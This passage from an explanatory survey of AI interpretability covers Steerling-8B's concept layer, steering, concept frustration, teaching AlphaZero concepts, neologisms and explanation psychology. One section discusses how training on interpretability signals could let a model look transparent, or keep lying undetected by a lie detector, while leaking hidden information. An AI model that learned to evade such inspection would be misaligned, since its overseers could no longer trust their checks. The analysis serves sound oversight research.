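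3. *Name the groups.* The Mistral model wrote a short label and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left just over 33,000 concepts.
4. *Label the training data.* The team trained a smaller model to predict concepts directly from text and ran it on about 11 billion chunks.

Nearly all the concepts describe subject matter. The exceptions include about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and eight for categories relevant to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the library and medicine for 8%. These shares reflect the training text rather than a judgment about what users need explained.

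The labels are usually relevant, but often only loosely. The Mistral model also rated 4.93 million predicted labels on text that the labeling model had not seen. The average was 2.94 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. On small samples of the earlier tags and concepts, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so the true quality may be somewhat better. Steerling-8B would also learn any systematic errors in these labels, as Schmalwasser and colleagues' image models did.

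### Splitting each output score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, whereas this one starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several passes. At each position, 32 layers compute a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would calculate its output scores directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

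h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … is the part made of known concepts, which are the ones in the library. Each k is an activation between 0 and 1, and each K is a list of numbers that the model has learned for that concept, called its embedding.
- û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … has the same form but uses 101,196 unknown concepts. These have no labels, and the model forms them during training.
- ε = h − k̂ − û is the residual, which is whatever remains.

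The score for a word y is the product of h with that word's output weights W_y, so it splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose a toy model with the hidden state (2.5, 1) has to finish the sentence "The apartment is close to the …". The output weights are (2, 1) for "station" and (0, 2) for "beach". The concept embeddings are (2, 0) for "public transport", (0, 2) for "seaside" and (1, 2) for an unknown concept. "Public transport" has an activation of 0.9, so it adds 0.9 × (2 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 3.6 to the score for "station".

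| Part | Activation | Added to "station" | Added to "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Seaside | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 2.0 |

If these were the only two words, "station" would have a probability of 98%. Removing the contribution of public transport and keeping the rest fixed would lower the score of "station" to 2.4 and its probability to 60%. Readers can calculate that change exactly from the table, without running the model again.

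The real model uses up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position. This total of 160 is far smaller than the full library but five times the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend, so Guide Labs' examples show only the largest contributions.

The residual was added later. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that rebuilt the hidden state from known and unknown concepts alone, so that nothing could bypass them. The Guide Labs team kept the residual after comparing the two designs in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, on which guessing would score 25%. The version without a residual leveled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with one.

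### What the training rewards

Nothing in this arithmetic makes the "public transport" variable respond to text about transport. That depends on the training loss, which adds four terms with equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

*L_LM*, the language modeling loss, penalizes wrong guesses about masked tokens, as in any diffusion language model.

*L_concept* compares the known concepts with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the model first combines its activations for the whole chunk:

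k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

Here the subscripts refer to tokens. If a chunk has three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93, so one strong activation is enough to satisfy the label.

*L_rec* trains the unknown part to match whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts that the labels say are present.

*L_indep* penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts. It works toward the same end as CB-LLM's adversary but looks only for linear relationships.

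The language modeling loss can still push extra information into the known concepts, because anything that helps predict the text lowers the loss. To limit this leakage, the team at first replaced the model's concept predictions with the labeled concepts. They reduced this to half the time during pretraining, then phased it out in mid-training, a shorter second stage on different data. They also randomly dropped parts of the residual so the model wouldn't depend on it too much.

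When the team completely phased out the substitution during pretraining of one small model, the model predicted text just as well, but the words that each concept promoted matched its label much less closely, with a rating of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. L_concept was active in both versions, so rewarding a model for detecting a concept was not enough to make the variable's effect on the output match its name.

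### The human test of the labels

A language model can write a fluent label for almost any set of words, so the Guide Labs team tested whether people would recognize the concepts. For each one, they listed words that are unusually common in chunks carrying its label. The measure is called lift:

lift = (frequency of the word in chunks with the concept) / (frequency of the word overall)

For example, if "mortgage" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about home finance and 0.002% of all words, its lift is 100.

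The team sampled 100 concepts from across the library. Nine annotators saw only the word lists, gave each list a name, and rated how clearly it formed a concept. In 55% of the 303 responses, they judged that the list formed a recognizable concept. They rated it borderline in 27% and incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

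| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

The low ratings for wrong names show that the annotators weren't just accepting any plausible name. The machine's labels had a larger advantage on the clearer word lists than on the confusing ones, which suggests that they described real patterns. Some of the machine's lead over the annotators may come from specialist knowledge, since many of the concepts are technical.

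Even so, the annotators judged names against words from the training text, and neither part of the study involved Steerling-8B's own variables. A label could fit its word list perfectly even if the variable with that label responded to something else.

Two other measurements do involve the model's variables. After mid-training, the Mistral judge rated how well the words most strongly promoted by each of a sample of concepts matched the concept's label, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports a score of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, which is the chance that the model gives a higher activation to a random text with a concept than to one without it. Both results are encouraging, but a Mistral model tagged the original text, named the concepts and judged the match, so any error in how it interprets a concept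 could affect both the labels and the test.

### Cost, size and benchmark scores

To measure the effect of the concepts, the Guide Labs team trained small models with and without them, using both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right prediction. They conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. One reason is that the library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The added parts make up about 89% of the smallest model in the comparison but about 4% of Steerling-8B.

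The team used the small models to predict that Steerling-8B would have a validation loss of 2.61 (lower is better). The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close given that Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computation as the largest training budget in the small-model comparison. The team did not train an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts, so the reduction in performance from adding concepts at that size is an estimate.

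Comparisons with other companies' models are a weaker substitute. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
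| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10% behind them as a group. It beats the two weakest and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. Those models had at least twice as much training compute and used different data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the concepts. The results show that a model with this structure can perform like a reasonable language model of its size, though the six others date from 2023 to early 2025.

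The team also found that models trained with more compute detected concepts better, had less overlap between known and unknown concepts, relied less on the residual, and matched concepts more closely to their labels. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the known and unknown parts more separate, while more data brought the concepts closer to their labels.

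Steerling-8B's own training was less orderly. The match with the labels peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining, then fell to 3.73 even as the model received more data. The overlap between the known and unknown parts rose sharply in the final third. The team attributes this to a schedule that masked increasing amounts of text at the same time as the model was relying more on its own concept predictions. Mid-training reduced the overlap by 19%. A forecast based on small models may therefore be wrong if the larger run goes less well.

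### Steering before and after mid-training

If a variable stands for a concept, increasing it should produce text about that concept. To steer Steerling-8B, a user chooses a concept, and the software adds the concept's embedding to the hidden states at the masked positions, starting at a chosen layer. The team tested this on 72 random concepts. The Mistral judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

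| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it damaged the writing. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the Guide Labs team added their embeddings. The team explains that the model had not learned to respond to such additions because it had never encountered them in training. These interventions failed on validity, one of the five conditions for inherent interpretability. A correct sum at the output does not guarantee that changes to earlier layers will have the intended effect.

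For mid-training, the team prepared about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens. In four short phases, they added concept embeddings at the labeled positions and used two new loss terms. One rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and the other rewarded it for giving more probability to words with a high lift for that concept.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the steering phases from that of the extra training. Both versions were trained on 10 billion more tokens, but only one went through the steering phases. That version scored 1.24 for concept and 1.14 for quality, while the other scored 1.21 and 0.99. Steering training therefore mainly improved the quality of the writing. Performance on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

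Even after mid-training, steering performed only about as well as prompting had before mid-training, and prompting may have improved too. Steering is still useful because, unlike prompting, it lets an auditor change one named variable and see whether the text changes as the variable's label suggests.

Suppressing a concept by subtracting its embedding lowers the scores of related words but raises the scores of words whose embeddings point in the opposite direction. When the team did this to a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. The team now lowers only the scores of words that the concept promotes. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes another method, which deletes the concept's contribution where the model splits its hidden state.

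Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies suppression to harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives. An auditor finds the concepts that contributed to the text and then suppresses them while the model is running. This depends on the harmful content passing through the suppressed concepts, because an unknown concept that carries some of the same information can still influence the output.

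### How much of a prediction has a human name

The technical report's headline measure is called concept contribution. For each word, it adds up the absolute sizes of the known and unknown parts and divides by the total for all three parts:

contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling-8B's average is 0.876, but the numerator includes the unknown concepts, so people can't necessarily read 87.6% of each prediction. In the toy example, the contribution for "beach" is (0.4 + 2.0) / (0.4 + 2.0 + 0.4), or 86%, although the named concepts supply only 14%. For "station", the contribution is 97%, and the named concepts supply 63%.

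The technical report doesn't give separate averages for the known and unknown parts. The release post charts the score breakdown, but its text gives only the combined figure, over 84%. Based on 0.876 alone, the share from human-named concepts could be anywhere from almost nothing to 87.6%. Guide Labs has released the model's weights and a notebook that calculates all three parts for each token, so other researchers could measure this share.

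One published example offers a hint. Asked whether to put all one's savings into a single stock, the model gave a cautious answer, and the Guide Labs team lists the five concepts that contributed most to one chunk of it:

- Risk and Danger: 0.017
- Investing and Capital Markets: 0.011
- Retail Speculative Trading: 0.0094
- Small Number Representations: 0.0085
- Second-Person Address: 0.0064

The concepts suit the answer well, but their numbers are small. The example doesn't include a scale. If the numbers are shares of the total, the five concepts together contribute about 5%. Hundreds of smaller contributions could still add up to a large share over a whole chunk, but someone reading only the top five would see very little of what produced the text.

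The measure also rises with changes unrelated to human concepts. When the team tested a larger, uncompressed set of embeddings for the unknown concepts in a small model, the contribution rose from about 0.80 to 0.90, but the match between known concepts and their labels stayed the same. Removing the residual from the design automatically raises the contribution to 1, as the team points out, even though the resulting model is worse.

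Another weakness is that the measure is calculated from one word's score at a time. In the toy example, the unknown concept adds 2.0 to the scores of both "station" and "beach", so it has no effect on the choice between them, but it still counts as a large contribution to each. A measure based on differences between the scores of competing words would be closer to what a user wants to know.

The team's definition requires a concept to have a description, and the unknown concepts have none when training ends. The documentation for Guide Labs' software package calls their output "residual features", which is fair because L_rec trains them to reconstruct whatever the labels leave out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) shows that people can name some of them afterwards from the words they promote. One appears to represent British spelling, and another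 represents "you" in six languages. The unknown concepts typically score 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure based on the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones. Naming the unknown concepts after training is much like labeling the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the labels need the same kind of checking.

### The objection to training on interpretability measures

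Soon after the release, a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected to the method. It compared the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output and noted that the loss rewards activations that match human labels. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could come to look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its output.

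For example, if someone trains a model until a lie detector stops finding lies, the model may have become honest, or it may still be lying in ways the detector misses. The detector can't distinguish these outcomes because it stopped being an independent test when it was used in training.

Unlike in this case, Steerling-8B's concepts are part of the sum that produces each score. In the toy model, the concept of public transport adds 3.6 to the score for "station". This answers the strongest version of the objection, that the concepts shown to users could have no connection to the output.

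An exact sum doesn't show that the model depends on the concepts or that their names are right. The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random. For the same reason, an intervention on a concept works only if it holds the residual fixed. If the model recalculated the residual after the concept changed, the two changes would cancel out.

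Only experiments can show whether the model depends on the known concepts. According to the release post, removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the known and unknown concepts together carry most of the information needed for the output. Neither that post nor the technical report describes the more informative test of removing the unknown concepts as well. The steering results show that at least some known concepts affect the text in the expected direction.

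The objection applies more strongly to the measures themselves. Concept detection and independence are terms in the training loss, and both L_rec and the random dropping of the residual push concept contribution upward. Good scores on these three measures show that the model learned what training rewarded. The match between concepts and the words they promote is better evidence, because it reached 3.73 during pretraining, when no loss term targeted it. The steering phases of mid-training directly rewarded words associated with each concept, so the later score of 3.77 is less independent of the training objective.

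A variable with leakage could score well on all four measures. For instance, a "sports" variable that also carried information about gender would still detect sports reliably, match its label and contribute to predictions. L_indep wouldn't penalize the extra information unless the unknown concepts also carried it. The leakage scores that Parisini and colleagues developed for classifiers might reveal it, but adapting them to text would require trustworthy labels for individual tokens, and people would need to check at least a sample of those labels.

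### What happens before the split

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after the 32 layers that compute the hidden state, so it shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the earlier layers computed them. For example, if the model added numbers by separate routes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, the concept layer would show only the result, perhaps as a contribution from a concept for arithmetic.

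Guide Labs offers a partial way to trace a concept back to the prompt. Because the model learned in training to handle masked tokens, the software can estimate a prompt word's influence by moving gradually from a mask to the actual word and adding up the effects on the output. Ismail and colleagues apply the same calculation to a concept's activation. It might show, for example, that "savings" and "stock" activated the concept for investing. This connects the prompt to the concept and the concept to the answer, but it doesn't show the steps in between.

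The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. In the savings example, it found text about diversification and risk. The Guide Labs team says this retrieval measures similarity, not influence, so a retrieved passage may have had no effect on the answer.

The library limits these explanations because it consists mostly of topics. "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Risk and Danger" describe what the savings answer is about, but they don't explain why it recommends caution. An answer that recommended putting everything into one stock would probably involve the same topics.

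## When people have no concept for what the model has learned

Concept lists and libraries start from ideas that people can already put into words, but a model may find a pattern that nobody has described. Suppose a network predicts from knee X-rays whose arthritis will get worse within five years. Some of its accuracy comes from a faint pattern in the bone that precedes damage but that no radiologist has named.

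If the network's designers restrict it to the concepts radiologists already use, it can't use the pattern and its predictions get worse, much as the strict bird model's did when it had only 22 concepts. If they let it keep a variable for the pattern, its predictions stay accurate but depend partly on something neither doctor nor patient can interpret, like the unknown concepts in Steerling-8B.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat this as a communication problem between people and machines, whose concepts only partly overlap. The Go program AlphaGo may have used a concept that only a machine had when it played the 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and the general idea behind it is still unclear.

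*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. But a strong program may not use those concepts throughout its computation. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold the same information in a form that is harder to detect, so the drop doesn't prove that they contain new concepts.

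Some researchers expect the gap between human and model concepts to close by itself. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *MAME*, a study of human and machine vision, suggests this may be why image networks and people have similar high-level features, though it also found a mismatch in low-level processing. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because systems that outperform people can do things people don't yet know how to do. But better performance doesn't have to come from new concepts. A chess program could win by examining more positions than any person can, using only ideas that every grandmaster knows.

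### Detecting a missing concept

Designers have to find out that a concept is missing before they can deal with the problem. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a test for cases where a missing concept makes the known ones seem to contradict each other. Their example is a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and has two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. At the equator, both are about 10,000 kilometres. Going 1,000 kilometres north changes them to about 9,000 and 11,000, so the traveler expects one to rise whenever the other falls. But Parisini and colleagues measure these distances along a sphere that passes through the traveler's position, so going down a tenth of the way to the Earth's center shortens both to about 9,000. The traveler needs a third concept, depth, to make sense of this.

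In a network, the test compares directions in the activations. A concept bottleneck model supplies the directions for known concepts, and a sparse autoencoder supplies unnamed ones. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unnamed direction. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

The two polar distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both of them, so S₁ × S₂ is positive. If S₁ is −0.6 and S₂ is −0.5, the strength of the frustration is 0.3. Each pair of known concepts is scored by the strongest frustration that any unnamed direction causes, and a model's overall score is the average over all pairs.

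Ordinary similarity depends only on the angle between two directions. The researchers' version gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction, using examples on which a separately trained network is close to undecided. In 50 simulations with a round Earth and 50 with a flat one, the weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth, while ordinary similarity did not distinguish the two. The researchers also detected frustration in real language and vision tasks, and found that adding the missing concept to a model reorganized the relationships among the known concepts.

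The test can miss an important concept that doesn't conflict with the known ones, as the flat Earth example shows. The models there also needed depth to predict whether a treasure was within a certain distance, but depth on a flat Earth is unrelated to the two known distances, so it causes no frustration. For the X-rays, suppose bone spurs and a narrowed joint usually occur together. The test would flag the unnamed pattern if it tended to accompany spurs but not narrowing, and would probably miss it if it was unrelated to both. Even when the test succeeds, it yields only a direction in the activations, and people still have to work out what it means.

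### Teaching people the model's concepts

One response to the dilemma is to let the model keep its concepts and teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess grandmasters. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through the lines of play that could follow. The researchers looked for concepts behind its plans in four steps:

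1. *Choose positions.* They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favored concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. *Find a vector.* They compared the activations along AlphaZero's preferred line, z⁺, with those along a line it had explored and rejected, z⁻. They then searched for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step of the two lines. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the rejected one, v = (1, 0) passes because 3 is more than 1, but v = (0, 1) fails. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
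3. *Test teachability.* They collected other positions that satisfied the same condition, called prototypes. An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them, served as the student. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
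4. *Test novelty.* They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match.

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than one in 50 survived. Students learned the surviving concepts much faster from prototypes than from random positions.

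Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
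|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares farther along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

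The scores are encouraging, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. It had no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, as there was for the student networks. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have raised scores just by prompting the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests.

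The grandmasters also seem to have learned to use ideas that nobody could state precisely. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the example positions for the bishop concept have in common. Radiologists might similarly learn to recognize the bone pattern by studying X-rays in which the network's variable is high or low. However, the grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's lines to see why a move worked, while radiologists would have only the X-ray and an outcome years later.

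Teachability also doesn't show that a concept is medically sound. The filter tests whether a student learns to agree with its teacher, and a student could learn the pneumonia model's misleading asthma rule just as easily. A hospital would have to check separately whether the bone pattern predicts damage, and why. A trained radiologist could then use the pattern, but might be able to explain it to a patient only by showing similar X-rays.

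### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words, or neologisms, for concepts that a model has learned but people lack. They argue that a good word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to use often. People can also combine a word with others, as in "houseboat", which is hard to do with a paragraph of description. An unfamiliar word may also remind researchers to check what a variable represents. If they call it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human idea.

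One objection is that existing language can already describe anything people understand, if necessary at length. The three researchers reply that long descriptions are cumbersome, which is convincing for concepts people use often. But a short name doesn't explain a concept nobody yet understands, and they concede that being able to refer to something is different from understanding it.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary, with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. The embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding. They then added requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer" to ordinary questions, and paired each question with one response that showed the concept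 and one that did not. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make the model more likely to produce the response that showed the concept. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when a user leaves the word out.

The researchers next asked Gemma what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or through a 12-question questionnaire. A stronger model condensed the questionnaire answers into a description. In a *plug-in test*, the researchers put the synonym or description in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect:

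share of the gap closed = (result − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

For one-sentence answers, Gemma's usual response had 42.9 sentences and the training examples had 1.2, so a response of 15.8 sentences would close 65% of the gap. The table shows four of the seven concepts tested this way.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
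| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words usually worked well, as did many of the descriptions, but a description can pass the plug-in test and still mislead a reader. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, although few people would take "lack" to mean "brief". Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

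For a word that produced incorrect answers, the description included an instruction to reply with random words or characters. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because nonsense is also incorrect. The plug-in test therefore shows that two expressions have a similar measured effect on a model, but not that they mean the same thing to a person.

In most of these experiments, people already understood the concept and used the word to convey it to the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried to convey a concept from the model to people. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the best and worst. Asking for "extremely" good responses in this new sense produced effusive writing with an average score of 3.8 out of 5, while asking for "extremely not" good ones produced refusals and an average of 3.2. People can use such a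 word to explore which qualities the model scores highly.

The later study's concept "likely" is the closest to the X-ray pattern. A response was "likely" if Gemini, a stronger model, gave it a higher probability than a reference response, which people can't tell by reading. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put examples in the prompt. Gemma could therefore use a concept that nobody had described in terms of the text itself. But no experiment tested whether the word helped people recognize a "likely" response.

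Similarly, if radiologists had a word for the bone pattern, they could use it in reports, look up how patients with the pattern fared, and ask whether it responds to treatment. They would still need example X-rays to learn what the word refers to. If a model described the pattern, they would have to test whether the description helped them find it in new images, since the description might help only other models.

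### Training the model to judge similarity as people do

The third response changes the model so that its internal organization is closer to people's. Image networks represent each picture as a list of numbers, and often place pictures close together for reasons that people would consider superficial. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that one network placed lizards near plants with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. They corrected such arrangements with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well.

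A network can do the same task by finding the two most similar pictures and leaving out the third. If S_ab is the similarity between pictures a and b, the probability that it pairs them is

P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

Suppose the pictures show a lizard, a dog and a leaf, and the similarities are 2 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and leaf. The network pairs the lizard with the leaf 67% of the time and with the dog 24% of the time. If most people would pair the two animals, training moves the lizard closer to the dog and farther from the leaf.

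The researchers started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. That was too few pictures to retrain large networks, so they first built a teacher model by fitting a simple transformation of an existing network's representations to the human answers, including how divided people were likely to be. This raised the network's agreement with people from 44% to 62%, close to the estimated ceiling of 67%. They used the teacher to generate judgments for 10 million sets of three photographs, then trained other networks to reproduce its probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

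Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the original and retrained networks against new judgments from 473 people. For broad distinctions, such as whether a dog is more like a fish or a chair, the original networks matched the majority's choice 36–57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66–69%. An individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The retrained networks were also less certain about the comparisons that took people longer to judge.

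Accuracy on other tasks also mostly improved. With only one labeled example per category, retraining helped in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and it raised accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs by up to 9.5 percentage points. Matching people more closely therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. When a network hasn't learned something people know, such as that lizards are animals, human judgments can supply it.

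These changes might make some explanations easier to follow. For example, a prototype network built on the retrained representations might match pictures more the way its viewers do. But Muttenthaler and colleagues did not build one or test explanations, and their method does not name a network's variables. It also trains the network toward a typical judgment, although they point out that people's ideas of similarity may differ between individuals and cultures.

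The method is least suited to the bone pattern. People who don't notice the pattern would judge two X-rays that differ only in that pattern to be alike, so training on their answers would push the network to treat them as alike too. The penalty for changing the original weights might preserve the pattern, but the published results can't show whether it would, because the benchmarks test only categories that people have already named, such as types of flower or breeds of pet. A network could improve on all of them while losing a pattern that nobody has named. To find out whether the bone pattern survives, a hospital would have to compare the network's five-year predictions before and after retraining.

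## Turning model variables into an explanation for a particular person

Even if every variable in a model has an accurate name, someone must still decide which variables to mention, to whom, and in what words. A lender's model might use dozens of variables, but a refused applicant wants an explanation of a sentence or two.

### What people expect of an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller thinks most designers of explainable AI have relied on their own idea of a good explanation. This is risky because the people who understand a model best are poor judges of what helps everyone else.

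One of his main findings is that people ask for contrasts. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the review, puts their questions in the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected. A loan applicant might ask why the lender refused her instead of approving her, or why it approved her sister instead of her. The answers can differ even though the model is the same. If the sisters have the same income, a low income may help explain the refusal, but it can't explain why the lender treated them differently. A contrast also makes the explainer's work easier, since the answer only has to cover what differs between the two cases, not every cause of either.

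Miller also found that people expect an explainer to select one or two causes from what may be an endless number, and that biases influence the choice. People expect the explainer to take account of what they already believe, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. For example, "Most people with your record default on their loans" is a poor explanation unless it comes with a reason for the pattern.

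That last expectation is the hardest for a machine learning model to meet, because a model trained on past loans usually has no information about what causes borrowers to default.

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes gist from exact detail. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store several versions of the same information at once, from the precise numbers to the bare meaning, and prefer to decide with the least precise version that still distinguishes their options. For example, someone planning a day at the beach may reduce an hourly rainfall forecast to "essentially no chance of rain".

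Understanding the gist of a number can take more knowledge than reading it. Broniatowski describes a classifier that gets 26.7% of yes-or-no cases right and another that gets 52.4% right. A novice would choose the second, but an expert would notice that it is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing all of the first one's answers would make them right 73.3% of the time.

In his medical example, a model estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and recommends against antibiotics. The detailed explanation lists the symptoms and the coefficient that multiplies each one. The gist is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and can harm other people if doctors prescribe them needlessly. The gist is more useful to a doctor or patient, but the points about side effects and harm to others come from general medical knowledge,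 because the model estimated only the chance of a bacterial infection.

### Weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned findings like Miller's into requirements for a method. An explanation should contrast the prediction with its alternatives, give a reason against each of them, break into simple parts, use quantities that people understand, and leave out whatever matters little. The researchers tried to meet these requirements with weight of evidence, a measure from information theory. For two hypotheses h and h′ and a piece of evidence e, it is

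woe(h/h′ : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

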